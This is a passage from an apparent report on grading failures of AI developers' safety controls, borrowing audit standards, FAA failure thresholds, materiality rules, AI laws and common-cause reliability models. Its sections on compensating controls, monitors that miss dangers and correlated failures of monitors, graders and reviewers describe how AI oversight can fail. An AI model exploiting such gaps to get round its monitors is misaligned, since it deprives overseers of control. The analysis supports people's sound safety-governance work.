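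Other studies also found that people interpret "remote" as a low probability. In *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, Doupnik and Richter found an average of about 16% among certified public accountants, compared with about 9% and 12% for auditors in two earlier American studies. They also cite research that found a range of probabilities between "remote" and "reasonably possible" that neither term covers. A 30% chance of a dangerous release would fall into that gap. Under the PCAOB's rule, it clearly counts as a reasonable possibility because it is more than remote, but an assessor who relies on an intuitive reading of the terms might not think so.

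Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers asked the question. Du and Stevens found clear thresholds in *Numeric‐to‐verbal translation of probability expressions in SFAS 5* when they gave accountants percentages and asked them to choose the matching phrase. In *Additional Evidence on the Need for Disclosure Reform*, Reimers (1992) also found that auditors and managers agreed within a reasonable range on what the three accounting terms mean. The problem Reimers identified was fitting all uncertainty into only three categories.

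People can also attach different numbers to the same word depending on the context. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995), in *Context‐Dependence of Auditors' Interpretations of the SFAS No. 5 Probability Expressions*, found that audit managers gave "probable" a higher percentage when the event was more common, which the standard-setter had not intended. If assessors read "reasonably possible" in the same way, they could start to require a higher probability without noticing as dangerous models became more common.

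The evidence is mixed on whether the size of a possible loss affects auditors' judgments. According to Doupnik and Richter, a 1981 study found that it affected how auditors read probability terms, while a 1985 study found no effect on their decisions about disclosure. In *Uncertainty Expressions in Accounting*, Zhang, De Zoysa and Cortese give a medical example of "severity bias", in which people give "possible deafness" a higher probability than "possible insomnia". Some assessors may therefore already adjust for the severity of the harm when they judge how likely it is, each by a different amount.

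How people interpret "remote" and "probable" also depends on their role. Aharony and Dotan (2004) report in *A Comparative Analysis of Auditor, Manager and Financial Analyst Interpretations* that financial analysts, who rely on company accounts, interpret both terms more conservatively than the managers who prepare the accounts and the auditors who check them. People outside an AI company might likewise disagree with its staff about which risks are remote.

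Stronger adjectives probably wouldn't help. AASB and KASB's *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (2015), a paper by staff of the Australian and Korean accounting standard-setters, reports preliminary results from a survey of more than 600 accountants in the two countries, who took "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" to mean much the same thing. Numbers do seem to help. Du, Stevens and McEnroe (2011), in *Improving consistency in interpreting SFAS 5 probability phrases*, found that people disagreed less when a percentage accompanied the phrase. This supports Tom Selling's request to the PCAOB for a number, and a scale for AI safety would benefit from a number next to each term.

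### Should the threshold fall as the harm grows?

Suppose an AI developer sets its cutoff for a remote chance at 16%. An assessor then finds a failed control that leaves a 10% chance of releasing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. That chance counts as remote, so the failure isn't a material weakness. Very few people outside the company would accept that result.

On the accounting scale, magnitude only determines whether an error could be material. Once an error passes that threshold, making it a thousand times larger doesn't change the likelihood needed for the top grade. This is easier to defend for accounts than for AI safety, because a company can restate its accounts and compensate investors but can't undo a death.

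One alternative is to hold the expected harm constant. If *H* is the size of the harm and *K* is the expected harm that people are willing to tolerate, the highest tolerable probability is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{K}{H}$$

If 16% were the right threshold for a failure that could kill ten people, the threshold for one that could kill 10,000 would be 0.016%. Someone who thinks a single large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total death toll would want the second threshold to be even lower.

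There is still a reasonable case for keeping one threshold. It gives "material weakness" a steady meaning, so a board can compare this year's failures with last year's. It is also harder to game, because under a sliding threshold a manager who argues that the harm would be smaller also gets a higher threshold. Someone with enough imagination can connect almost any lapse to a catastrophe, so a very low threshold could bring back the worry over far-fetched errors that the PCAOB tried to end in 2007. If every late form counted as a material weakness, the board couldn't tell which failure to fix first.

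These objections seem strongest against a threshold that slides continuously. A company could leave less room for bargaining by fixing a few categories of harm, each with its own threshold, before anyone knows which control has failed. Alternatively, it could keep a single threshold and rely on the "prudent officials" test to raise the grade when the stakes are high, but then each assessor would have to decide alone how much a catastrophe should count.

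### One in a billion

Aviation has used stepped thresholds for decades. The FAA sorts failures of aircraft systems by the severity of their effects and allows a lower probability for each more severe category.

| Category | Example of the effect | Permitted likelihood | Upper limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
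| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

The permitted probability falls a hundredfold at each step. "Remote" here means a chance of at most about 1 in 100,000 per hour of flight, whereas the auditors in Harrison and Tomassini's study used it for any probability up to 16%.

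The famous figure of one in a billion comes from fairly rough reasoning about Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA tells it, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours and that about 10% of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that the new airplane should do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that it had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures of this kind, and divided the allowance equally:

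$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 10\%}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

The number is so small partly because it covers only one flight hour. In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, each type of catastrophic failure that just meets the limit would have about a 0.1% chance of happening in a year. That is still far below 16%, but it is easier to imagine than one in a billion.

An AI developer couldn't copy the figure directly. AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, so the developer would have to choose between a chance per release, per year, or per month in service. AI also has no long record of accidents from which to derive an acceptable rate, so someone would have to decide how much total risk is tolerable. Dividing that total among the possible causes is the step that carries over best. A company that accepted a 1% chance of an unreviewed dangerous release in a year, and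 found ten separate ways for one to happen, could allow each of them 0.1%.

### Can anyone estimate such small chances?

One objection is that nobody can measure probabilities like these for AI. By the formula for clean records, showing that a review fails less than once in a billion times would take about 3 billion reviews without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a thousand would take about 3,000. Aircraft engineers often have data on how frequently a valve or sensor breaks, but an AI release depends on people judging models that differ from any they have judged before.

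The FAA's own guidance supports part of this objection. According to the guidance, quantitative estimates of flight crew errors are not currently feasible, and a safety committee's errors are at least as hard to quantify. The guidance also excludes sabotage from its definition of external events, but AI safety controls have to stop people who deliberately look for the weakest point, and their attacks aren't random the way bird strikes are.

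Engineers estimate the probability of a billion-to-one failure by combining the probabilities of the events that would cause it, rather than by observing such failures directly. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a one in a thousand chance of being present, and a second failure has a one in a million chance of occurring per flight hour. The combination would be catastrophic, and if the two are independent, its probability is one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA wants specific studies to support the assumption of independence, covering shared causes such as a fire, a design error or a repeated maintenance mistake. Two AI safety reviewers who rely on the same flawed capability test would not be independent, even if they worked separately.

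Aviation also has rules for cases where a probability estimate is unavailable or not good enough. Manufacturers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and design the airplane so that this isn't catastrophic. An AI assessor could apply the same rule by asking whether one lapse would be enough to let a dangerous model out. The assessor would need to understand the company's controls well, but wouldn't need to estimate how often people make mistakes.

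For complex systems that can't be tested exhaustively, the FAA accepts disciplined development methods and requires more rigor as the possible harm grows. When safety depends on the crew, it asks whether the warning will appear, whether the crew will recognize it, and whether they can reasonably be expected to act in time. An assessor could ask a safety committee almost the same questions. For some cabin equipment used in evacuations, the FAA dropped the probability rule because evacuations vary too much. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

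Under the guidance, a manufacturer that can't validate data its case depends on should also build in extra caution or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. With a new type of system, it may be able to relax some of that caution later, as experience in service provides the missing data. By the same rule, an AI developer that can't support a low estimate would get the higher grade until it can.

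Under that rule, nearly every failed review of a developer's strongest model would get the top grade, because at present hardly any developer could show from its record that such a failure leaves only a tiny chance of disaster. Defenders of a fixed threshold worry about this loss of information. Graders can recover some of it by looking at how the controls are structured. A lapse that leaves two separate safeguards in place is less serious than one that leaves none, even if nobody can put a trustworthy number on either. A scale for AI might therefore use percentages where people can debate them with evidence, perhaps 10% for limited harm and 1% for serious harm, and use rules about single failures and the independence of safeguards where the harm could be catastrophic.

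## What replaces a material misstatement

No one can apply these thresholds until someone decides which harms are limited, serious or catastrophic. Accountants make a similar decision when they judge whether an error is material, and they have decades of experience doing so.

### How accountants decide what matters

Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The test therefore depends on the people who read the accounts. A $1 million error could be trivial at one company and the difference between profit and loss at another.

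Auditors usually want a number to start from. A common rule of thumb treats an error below 5% of income as immaterial unless it involves egregious conduct, such as senior managers stealing from the company. If the company in the payments example earns $400 million a year, the threshold is $20 million, which matches the materiality figure in that example.

In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), known as SAB 99, SEC staff told companies and auditors that exclusive reliance on any numerical threshold "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The staff rejected the reasoning of managers and an auditor in an example where a company's errors together overstate its net income by 4%. They let the errors stand because no item is wrong by more than 5%.

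The staff had no objection to the 5% rule as a first step, but they wanted auditors to look at the circumstances as well. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, affects whether the company complies with its loan terms, raises managers' pay, or conceals an unlawful transaction. The staff were especially suspicious of managers who deliberately misstate earnings by just under the threshold, because those managers presumably think investors would care.

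SAB 99 sets out the staff's views and isn't a formal SEC rule, but it has lasted. When it turned 25, Thomson Reuters (2024) reported that experts thought it had fared well. (One of them was Lynn Turner, the former SEC chief accountant who was its architect.)

### Money, ceilings and corrections

Materiality works partly because accounts have a common unit, money. An auditor can add an error in inventory to an error in unpaid bills and compare the total with a $20 million threshold. The harms from a dangerous AI model could include deaths, stolen data and a city without electricity, and there is no agreed way to add those up.

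The possible error in an account also has a ceiling, at least for overstatements, which generally can't exceed the recorded amount. Suppose the payments company keeps $5,000 in a petty cash box. Even if the cashier steals all of it, the error would be far below $20 million. The PCAOB tells auditors that they don't need to test a control whose failure would leave no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, so they can skip the controls over the box. It is harder to identify controls that can be skipped at an AI developer, because a general-purpose model has no recorded amount that limits the harm it could cause.

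A company can correct its accounts by issuing a restatement, although this doesn't return the money that investors lost by trading on the wrong figures. An AI developer can release a corrected model, but this doesn't change or remove copies of the old one on other people's computers.

How much of this is missing depends on how the developer releases the model. Suppose a developer skips its test for whether a new model can help people make biological weapons, and someone notices after nine days. In one case, the developer hosts the model on its own servers, where 200,000 people use it through the developer's website, and switches it off. In the other, the developer has published the model's weights and deletes the download page, but people have already downloaded the file 5,000 times.

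The lapse is the same in both cases, but most people would probably consider the second worse. A good replacement for materiality should account for the difference.

### The legal line at 50 people

*California SB 53* (2025) already sets a threshold for harm from AI. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

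The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same figures, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models, takes a different approach. It sets deadlines for reporting several types of serious incident, and a single death is enough to trigger a deadline.

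| Law, bill or code | Harm that counts | Stolen weights with nobody hurt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Not an incident in itself | Enacted September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | The same | Not an incident in itself | Final version signed March 2026, effective January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | The same | A critical safety incident | Bill introduced July 2026 |
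| EU Code | One death, or serious harm to health, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure | Report within five days, if the breach is serious | Published July 2025, voluntary |

The dates for New York come from a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The federal bill has moved more slowly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, another member was still pushing for a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee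 this Summer*, 2026).

A binding law underlies the EU's voluntary Code. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, with powers that include recalling a model.

The number 50 has no special justification. An earlier draft of SB 53, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, set the threshold at more than 100 people but used the same $1 billion. The laws set separate thresholds for people and property, so they don't supply a common unit. If the two figures were an exchange rate, the change from 100 people to 50 would have doubled the dollar value of a person from $10 million to $20 million, which legislators almost certainly didn't intend.

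They do provide a figure that neither a developer nor its auditor can choose after a failure. But the figure doesn't separate the two skipped tests, because help with a biological weapon could contribute to more than 50 deaths whether the model is hosted or published.

An assessor also has to use the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, rather than that of a "critical safety incident", because severity on the accounting scale doesn't depend on whether harm has occurred. The skipped test would not be a reportable incident in either case, since nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived its developer. Using the definition of catastrophic risk is still slightly circular, because it already contains the word "material".

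The FRONTIER Act comes closer to distinguishing the cases. It gives the release of model weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a model is deployed that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that hosted a model for a year and then published its weights would have to reassess the risk. This provision establishes when a company must do a review, but not how serious it is to skip one.

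The European deadlines look more like a severity scale. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. But the order may have more to do with how quickly the authorities need to act, since regulators presumably don't consider a death less serious than a disruption of infrastructure. "Irreversible" describes the disruption in this list, so it wouldn't distinguish a published model from a hosted one either. The law firm Latham & Watkins also notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

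All of the American texts count harm from a *single* incident, so they don't cover large losses spread across unrelated incidents. If criminals used a published model to commit a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

The legal line is therefore best used as a first step, which is how SEC staff wanted auditors to use the 5% rule. An assessor could then ask questions modelled on SAB 99, such as whether the missing test hid a jump in capability since the last model, whether the result would have triggered a legal duty, and whether anyone's bonus depended on the launch date. If managers scheduled the test for the week after launch because they expected bad news, the lapse is serious even if the best estimate of the possible harm is 45 deaths.

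New York will need some way to judge how severe a violation is. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, "based on the severity of the violation", but its definitions don't cover severity. A developer can violate the Act by failing to follow its own safety framework. The FRONTIER Act similarly refers to a "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" in its rules on when outside verifiers lose their licences, but its list of definitions includes none of those terms.

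### The developer's own tiers

A developer could instead use the capability tiers in its safety framework. SB 53 allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", and the EU's Code describes tiers that each correspond to a level of risk from a model. For example, a skipped test would then be a more severe failure for a model at OpenAI's "Critical" level than for one that had crossed no threshold.

Capability tiers are more practical than a death count. The company defines them before anything goes wrong and already uses them to decide which safeguards a model needs, so nobody has to estimate deaths while arguing about a grade. Tiers also reflect the model's abilities fairly directly, while the legal threshold depends on a long chain of guesses about what someone might do with those abilities.

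However, the hosted model and the published model again belong in the same tier, because they are the same model and most frameworks base the tier on what a model can do. The harm also depends on who can access the model.

A company can also change its own tiers. If it raises a threshold in June, a lapse that would have been a material weakness in May could be graded a significant deficiency, even though the control has not improved. An auditor could address this by applying the thresholds in force when the lapse occurred. Comparing companies is harder, because one developer's second tier may be another's third.

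Capability tests determine a model's tier, so when the failed control is itself a capability test, as in both cases here, nobody knows which tier the model belongs in. The assessor should then assume the highest tier that the company's sound evidence hasn't ruled out. For example, if last year's smaller model came close to the biological threshold, the assessor should assume the new one has crossed it. Companies would dislike this, but they could usually avoid this assumption by running the missing test.

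### Who can reach the model, and for how long

Under the accounting standard, magnitude depends partly on *exposure*, the amount of money that passes through the failed control. For an AI model, exposure would depend on how many people can use the model, for how long, with what level of access, and whether the company can withdraw it.

The two cases differ clearly on these measures. The hosted model had 200,000 users for nine days, and the company could see what they asked and block them. With the published model, the company doesn't know how many people have it, the exposure has no end, and users can try to train the safeguards out of their copies.

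The number of users is less informative than it looks. Suppose that one user in a million would manage to cause a disaster with the model. If users act independently, the chance that at least one of *N* users does so is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{N}$$

With 200,000 users, the chance of a disaster is about 18%. With 2 million it is about 86%, and with 20 million close to certainty. The extra users make a disaster more likely without making it bigger. For this kind of harm, an assessor should count users only when judging likelihood, because counting them in magnitude too would raise the grade twice for the same fact. Fraud is different because each additional scammer adds victims, so the total harm grows with the number of users.

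A headcount can also understate exposure. If only 40 employees have a version of the model without any safeguards, each of them could still do more with it than an ordinary customer could. The level of access therefore matters too, and it rises roughly from chatting with a model, to training it further on one's own data, to holding the weights.

Exposure alone can't determine how severe a failure is, because a failure in a harmless model with 100 million users would be graded as worse than one in a dangerous model with 500 users. It has to be combined with some measure of what the model can do, such as the legal line or a capability tier.

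Of the four measures, reversibility best explains why the published model seems worse. Even with a hosted model, a failure is only partly reversible, because switching the model off ends people's access but doesn't remove instructions that someone saved on the first day. Stealing the weights has much the same effect as publishing them, although the thief may keep them private. That is a good reason for the European and federal texts to treat stolen weights as an incident before anyone is hurt.

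By analogy with the accounting scale, a company that skips a test and later withdraws the model should probably get only partial credit for the withdrawal. The ability to withdraw a model limits the harm, but needing to do so is more like having to restate the accounts, which auditors treat as a sign of a material weakness.

### When every lapse is a material weakness

Whichever measure an assessor chooses, the lack of a ceiling causes trouble:

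1. The grade depends on what could have happened, whether or not it did.
2. For a highly capable model, someone can nearly always describe a way for a lapse to end in mass deaths.
3. The possible harm is therefore always above the line, and magnitude no longer separates one lapse from another.
4. That leaves likelihood. But if the threshold for likelihood falls as the harm grows, a catastrophe needs only a tiny chance to count, and developers can rarely prove that the chance is smaller still.
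5. Every lapse then meets both tests for a material weakness.

At this point the scale no longer distinguishes minor failures from serious ones. The board receives a list of 30 failures, all with the top grade. Every developer gets an adverse opinion every year, so outsiders can't use the opinions to compare developers. Staff also have less reason to report a small lapse if they know it will get the same grade as a disaster.

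A company has a limited number of engineers and has to decide what they should fix first. A scale that grades every failure as critical can't help with that decision, even though everything around a sufficiently dangerous model may really be critical.

Another response is to require a plausible route from the lapse to the harm. This removes some far-fetched cases, and the chain of probabilities for a dangerous release helps check the route. The requirement helps less for the strongest models, because there is often too little evidence about what they can do to call a route implausible.

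### Grading by what the control is for

A better way to avoid saturation is to grade a failure by the worst outcome that the failed control guards against for the model in question, rather than by the worst outcome anyone can imagine. Auditors do something similar when they start from the money that passes through the failed control and ignore the rest of the company's assets.

If a filter for biological questions fails on a model that could help build a weapon, the result could be mass deaths, while a failed phishing filter on the same model could lead to fraud. If the biological filter fails on a small translation model that sound tests have shown to know very little biology, the failure needs fixing but isn't very serious.

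Developers that follow the EU's Code should already have much of what they need for this. In the Code, a "systemic risk scenario" is a situation in which a risk from a model might materialise, and "risk modelling" is working out the pathways that lead to it. A company could link each control to the scenarios it is supposed to block, and an assessor could look up the worst of those scenarios when the control fails.

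This rule requires someone to write and update the list, which can only contain dangers that people have thought of. A company could also describe its controls narrowly to get lower severity grades, for example by claiming that the biological filter exists only to prevent embarrassing headlines. The company should therefore finalize its descriptions before any failure occurs, and any control without a description should be assigned the worst scenario for that model.

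The rule also does little to distinguish between failures of a control that guards against every kind of harm. A safety committee's approval is supposed to stop any dangerous release, so for a strong model the worst outcome of a failure is always a catastrophe. Perhaps that is correct, since the committee is the control a company most needs. But a meeting that one member missed would have the same magnitude as a meeting that never took place, and the assessor would have to separate them by likelihood alone.

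### Marking what nobody can take back

The skipped test guards against the same danger whether the model is hosted or published, so the control's purpose doesn't distinguish the two cases. An assessor can distinguish them by treating irreversibility as a separate factor. The table applies the control's purpose and irreversibility to four lapses.

| Lapse | Worst outcome anyone can imagine | Worst outcome the control guards against | What withdrawal achieves |
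|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons test skipped, weights published | Mass deaths | Mass deaths | Almost nothing, because the copies still work |
| Weapons test skipped, hosted model | Mass deaths | Mass deaths | Ends access, but users keep what they saved |
| Phishing filter off for a week, hosted model | Mass deaths, if a stolen password belongs to a power station | Fraud | Stops new emails |
| Biological filter off, small hosted translation model | Mass deaths, through a mistranslated evacuation order | Very little | Ends access |

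The second column doesn't distinguish between the lapses. The third separates the weapons tests from the other two, and the last separates the published model from the hosted one.

The assessor could raise the grade by one step when the company can't reverse a release. This keeps the scale simple but has no effect on lapses that are already at the top. Both weapons tests might be material weaknesses, in which case the extra step wouldn't change the grade in the case that prompted it. Alternatively, the assessor could report irreversibility separately, beside the grade. This always keeps the information, but the board then has to decide whether an irreversible significant deficiency is worse than a reversible material weakness.

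Either way, companies that publish weights would look worse than companies that host their models, even if their staff made the same mistakes. Supporters of open publication could call this unfair, because publishing a model also has benefits, such as letting outside researchers study it. For deciding whether to release a model, the FRONTIER Act would count those benefits, since it treats risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But an auditor who finds an unapproved payment doesn't lower the severity grade because the company got a bargain, and a severity grade for AI probably shouldn't include benefits either.

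There is a risk on the other side too. A company that hosts its models may start to think that no lapse is very serious because it can always switch the model off. That is only true if it can act before the harm is done:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{withdraw}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

In the hosted case, the company took nine days to notice the missing test. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon might need months of further help, so cutting off access on the tenth day could still make a difference. A cyberattack might be over in an afternoon, so for that danger the hosted release was effectively irreversible too, and assessors should mark it that way. They should also ask for evidence of the times, because a company that has never practised withdrawing a model doesn't know how long it takes.

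## When another control makes up for the failed one

The company that skipped the weapons test might reply that its monitoring systems were scanning users' requests all along and would have caught anyone who tried to misuse a dangerous ability, even if testers hadn't found that ability first. If this is true, the monitoring would be a *compensating control*, one that catches what the failed control let through, and it could lower the failure's severity grade.

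The PCAOB gives credit for a compensating control only if it operates "at a level of precision that would prevent or detect" a material error. At the payments company, where a $20 million error is material, suppose that the finance director compares each department's monthly payments with its budget and looks into any difference above $30 million. This review can't make up for missing second approvals, even if the director does it faithfully, because a $20 million error would fall below the threshold. A threshold of $19 million might not be low enough either. In *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies*, the nine accounting firms say that the precision should allow for further undetected errors. Two departments could each have an undetected $15 million error, and together these would be material.

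AI safety has no dollar threshold to compare a control with, so an assessor would have to ask about precision in another way. Four questions seem to cover it:

1. Did the other control run on this model, for the whole period?
2. Could it detect this particular danger?
3. Would it have acted before the harm became irreversible?
4. Does it fail independently of the control that failed?

These questions are a proposal, but each has some basis in the accounting rules. Under those rules, there should be evidence that a control operated, the control must be precise and timely, and auditors should consider whether controls depend on each other.

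### Monitoring in place of a skipped test

An assessor can check the hosted model's records to see whether the monitoring ran. The records should show that it covered all nine days and all 200,000 users, including any business customers whose contracts limit what the company may log. No such records exist for the published model, because the company can't see how people use their copies.

Even a monitor that ran the whole time may not detect the right danger. The skipped test would have measured what the model can do, while the monitor looks for users who seem to want something harmful. The monitor will probably detect a fraud campaign that sends thousands of messages more easily than one person who needs a few answers. It also has to catch every user who tries to exploit a dangerous ability, whereas a capability test needs to find that ability only once. If the monitor has a 90% chance of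 catching each user, and ten of them try independently, the chance that it catches them all is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

A safeguard can also be too small for the accident that happens. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes how an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel in 2008. The release rate was well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis, and the engineers had to change their protective measures. An AI developer that tuned its monitoring for last year's model may likewise have underestimated the worst case.

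Whether a monitor acts in time depends on what it does when it finds something. A monitor that blocks a dangerous answer before the user sees it works almost like a preventive control. If it instead queues the conversation for later review, the user already has the answer, and closing the account afterwards helps only if the user still needs more from the model. For the published model, any compensating control had to act before the weights went online.

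The assessor multiplies the answers to these questions to get the overall chance of stopping the harm. As an invented example, suppose the assessor thinks there is a 95% chance that the monitor was running for a given conversation, an 80% chance that it would then recognise the danger, and a 70% chance that it would then act in time. Each figure is fairly high, but together they give only a 53% chance of stopping the harm.

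Independence may be the hardest condition to meet in the case of the hosted model. Developers often use capability tests to decide how strict the safeguards should be. If nobody ran the test, perhaps nobody turned on the strictest monitoring. In that case, skipping the test also weakened the control the company now relies on. The company could have avoided this by applying its strictest monitoring to every new model until the test results came in.

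| Question | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Did it run? | Probably, and the logs can show it | No, the company can't see the copies |
| Could it detect this danger? | Perhaps, if someone has tried it on similar cases | No |
| Would it act in time? | Yes if it blocks answers, often not if staff review them later | No, the copies are already out |
| Does it fail independently? | Only if its strictness didn't depend on the skipped test | The question doesn't arise |

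If all four questions have good answers, the lapse for the hosted model might drop from a material weakness to a significant deficiency. Monitoring can't lower the grade for the published model, but another control might, such as a test of the same version for the same danger, done before publication by an outside laboratory the company had hired.

### When two controls fail together

If two controls each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but it is 10%, the same as for a single technique, if they always fail in the same situations.

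Real controls usually fall in between. Reliability engineers often describe them with the *beta-factor model*, which comes from Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) calls it the first model of its kind applied in practical risk studies.

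The model splits a component's failures into two groups. A fraction, β, comes from causes that disable every component in the group at once, such as a flood or a mistake in a shared maintenance procedure. The remaining failures are independent. If each of two controls fails with probability *Q*, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^2$$

The first term is the chance of a shared failure. The second is the chance that both controls happen to fail separately. If each control fails 10% of the time and a fifth of the failures share a cause, the result is

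$$0.2 \times 0.1 + (0.8 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.02 + 0.0064 \approx 2.6\%$$

This is more than two and a half times the figure for independent controls, and about three quarters of it comes from the shared causes.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two controls fail | All of three controls fail | Second control fails, given that the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 10% |
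| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 26% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 53% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

At a β of 20%, adding a third control only reduces the chance of total failure from 2.6% to 2.1%. Halving β would reduce it to 1.8% with just two controls. A company could also replace the second control with a less reliable one that shares none of the first one's weaknesses. Even if the replacement failed 20% of the time, both would fail together only 2% of the time. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over techniques that fail less often.

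The last column matters most when an assessor grades a lapse that has already happened. The 2.6% is the chance that both controls will fail, before anyone knows how either performed. Once the company has skipped the test, the first failure is certain, and the chance that the monitoring fails too is 26%. That is well above the 16% at which the auditors in Harrison and Tomassini's survey stopped calling something remote. If the controls were independent, the chance would be 10%, below that threshold, so the assumption about shared causes could decide the grade.

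Nobody knows what β is for AI safety controls, and industries with much more experience have underestimated it. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values of 11% to 20% for different types of equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. The results also varied widely between installations, so a developer shouldn't simply borrow an average.

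The model assumes that a shared cause disables every control. According to the nuclear guide, this is reasonably accurate for up to about three or four components but too pessimistic for larger groups. The model also treats the components as alike, although a capability test isn't much like a monitor. And it doesn't cover cases where one control's failure directly weakens another. If a skipped test leaves the monitoring on a low setting, for example, the assessor should trace that link separately instead of including it in β.

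### Where shared failures come from

The nuclear guide classifies the ways one cause can affect several components as functional, spatial or human connections. All three exist at an AI company. The test and the monitor may use the same software, run in the same data centre, or come from the same team, with the same idea of what a dangerous answer looks like. A single switch may even control two safeguards, as at Anthropic, where one switch disabled both filtering and logging.

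Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. *N-version programming* is the practice of having several groups write the same program separately, in the hope that their mistakes will differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this idea and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and also found substantial overlap in the failures.

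The same problem affects language models that grade test answers or monitor conversations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often with models from the same developer, and with models that were individually accurate. A company that upgrades both its grader and its monitor may therefore improve each one but make their remaining errors more alike.

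Adding a different kind of automated judge may not make up for one that failed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised grading models and found that their errors were correlated, even with each vendor's more expensive version. Agreement between two automated judges is therefore weak evidence that both are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that when models consistently make the same errors, there is no contradiction for a checker to find.

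When both controls are people, the second person may rely on the first. Nuclear engineers estimate this effect with equations from a handbook known as THERP:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = a + (1-a)k$$

Here *k* is the second person's normal error rate, and *a* is the degree of dependence, which the handbook sets at 5% for low, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. A reviewer who normally misses 10% of problems would miss 55% under high dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook documented no basis for these percentages, though engineers have used them for over four decades. In a preliminary analysis of student operators on a reactor simulator, they estimated degrees of dependence from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rested on only one or two joint failures, so they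 are very rough.

They found that dependence was lower when the two actions involved different parts of the control screen, although this finding is just as preliminary. A company might therefore get a similar benefit by giving its second reviewer the raw test results instead of the first reviewer's summary.

Commercial pressure can also weaken two controls that have no technical link. The launch date that led a manager to skip the test may also have led the company to start monitoring with half the planned staff. An assessor should therefore ask why the first control failed before deciding whether the second was independent.

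### Grading a failure in a supporting system

Some controls only support other controls, so their failure alone can't let a dangerous model out. A *model registry*, for example, is a database that records each version of a model, the tests it has passed and whether the safety committee has approved it. If someone enters the wrong status, the model stays where it is until another system acts on the entry.

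An assessor could trace such a failure through the controls that depend on it, as in the earlier example of unreviewed changes to payment software. That example followed the Institute of Internal Auditors' Guide to the Assessment of IT Risk (GAIT). Under this method, the assessor also checks whether another control achieved the same purpose and whether normal operations would have exposed the problem.

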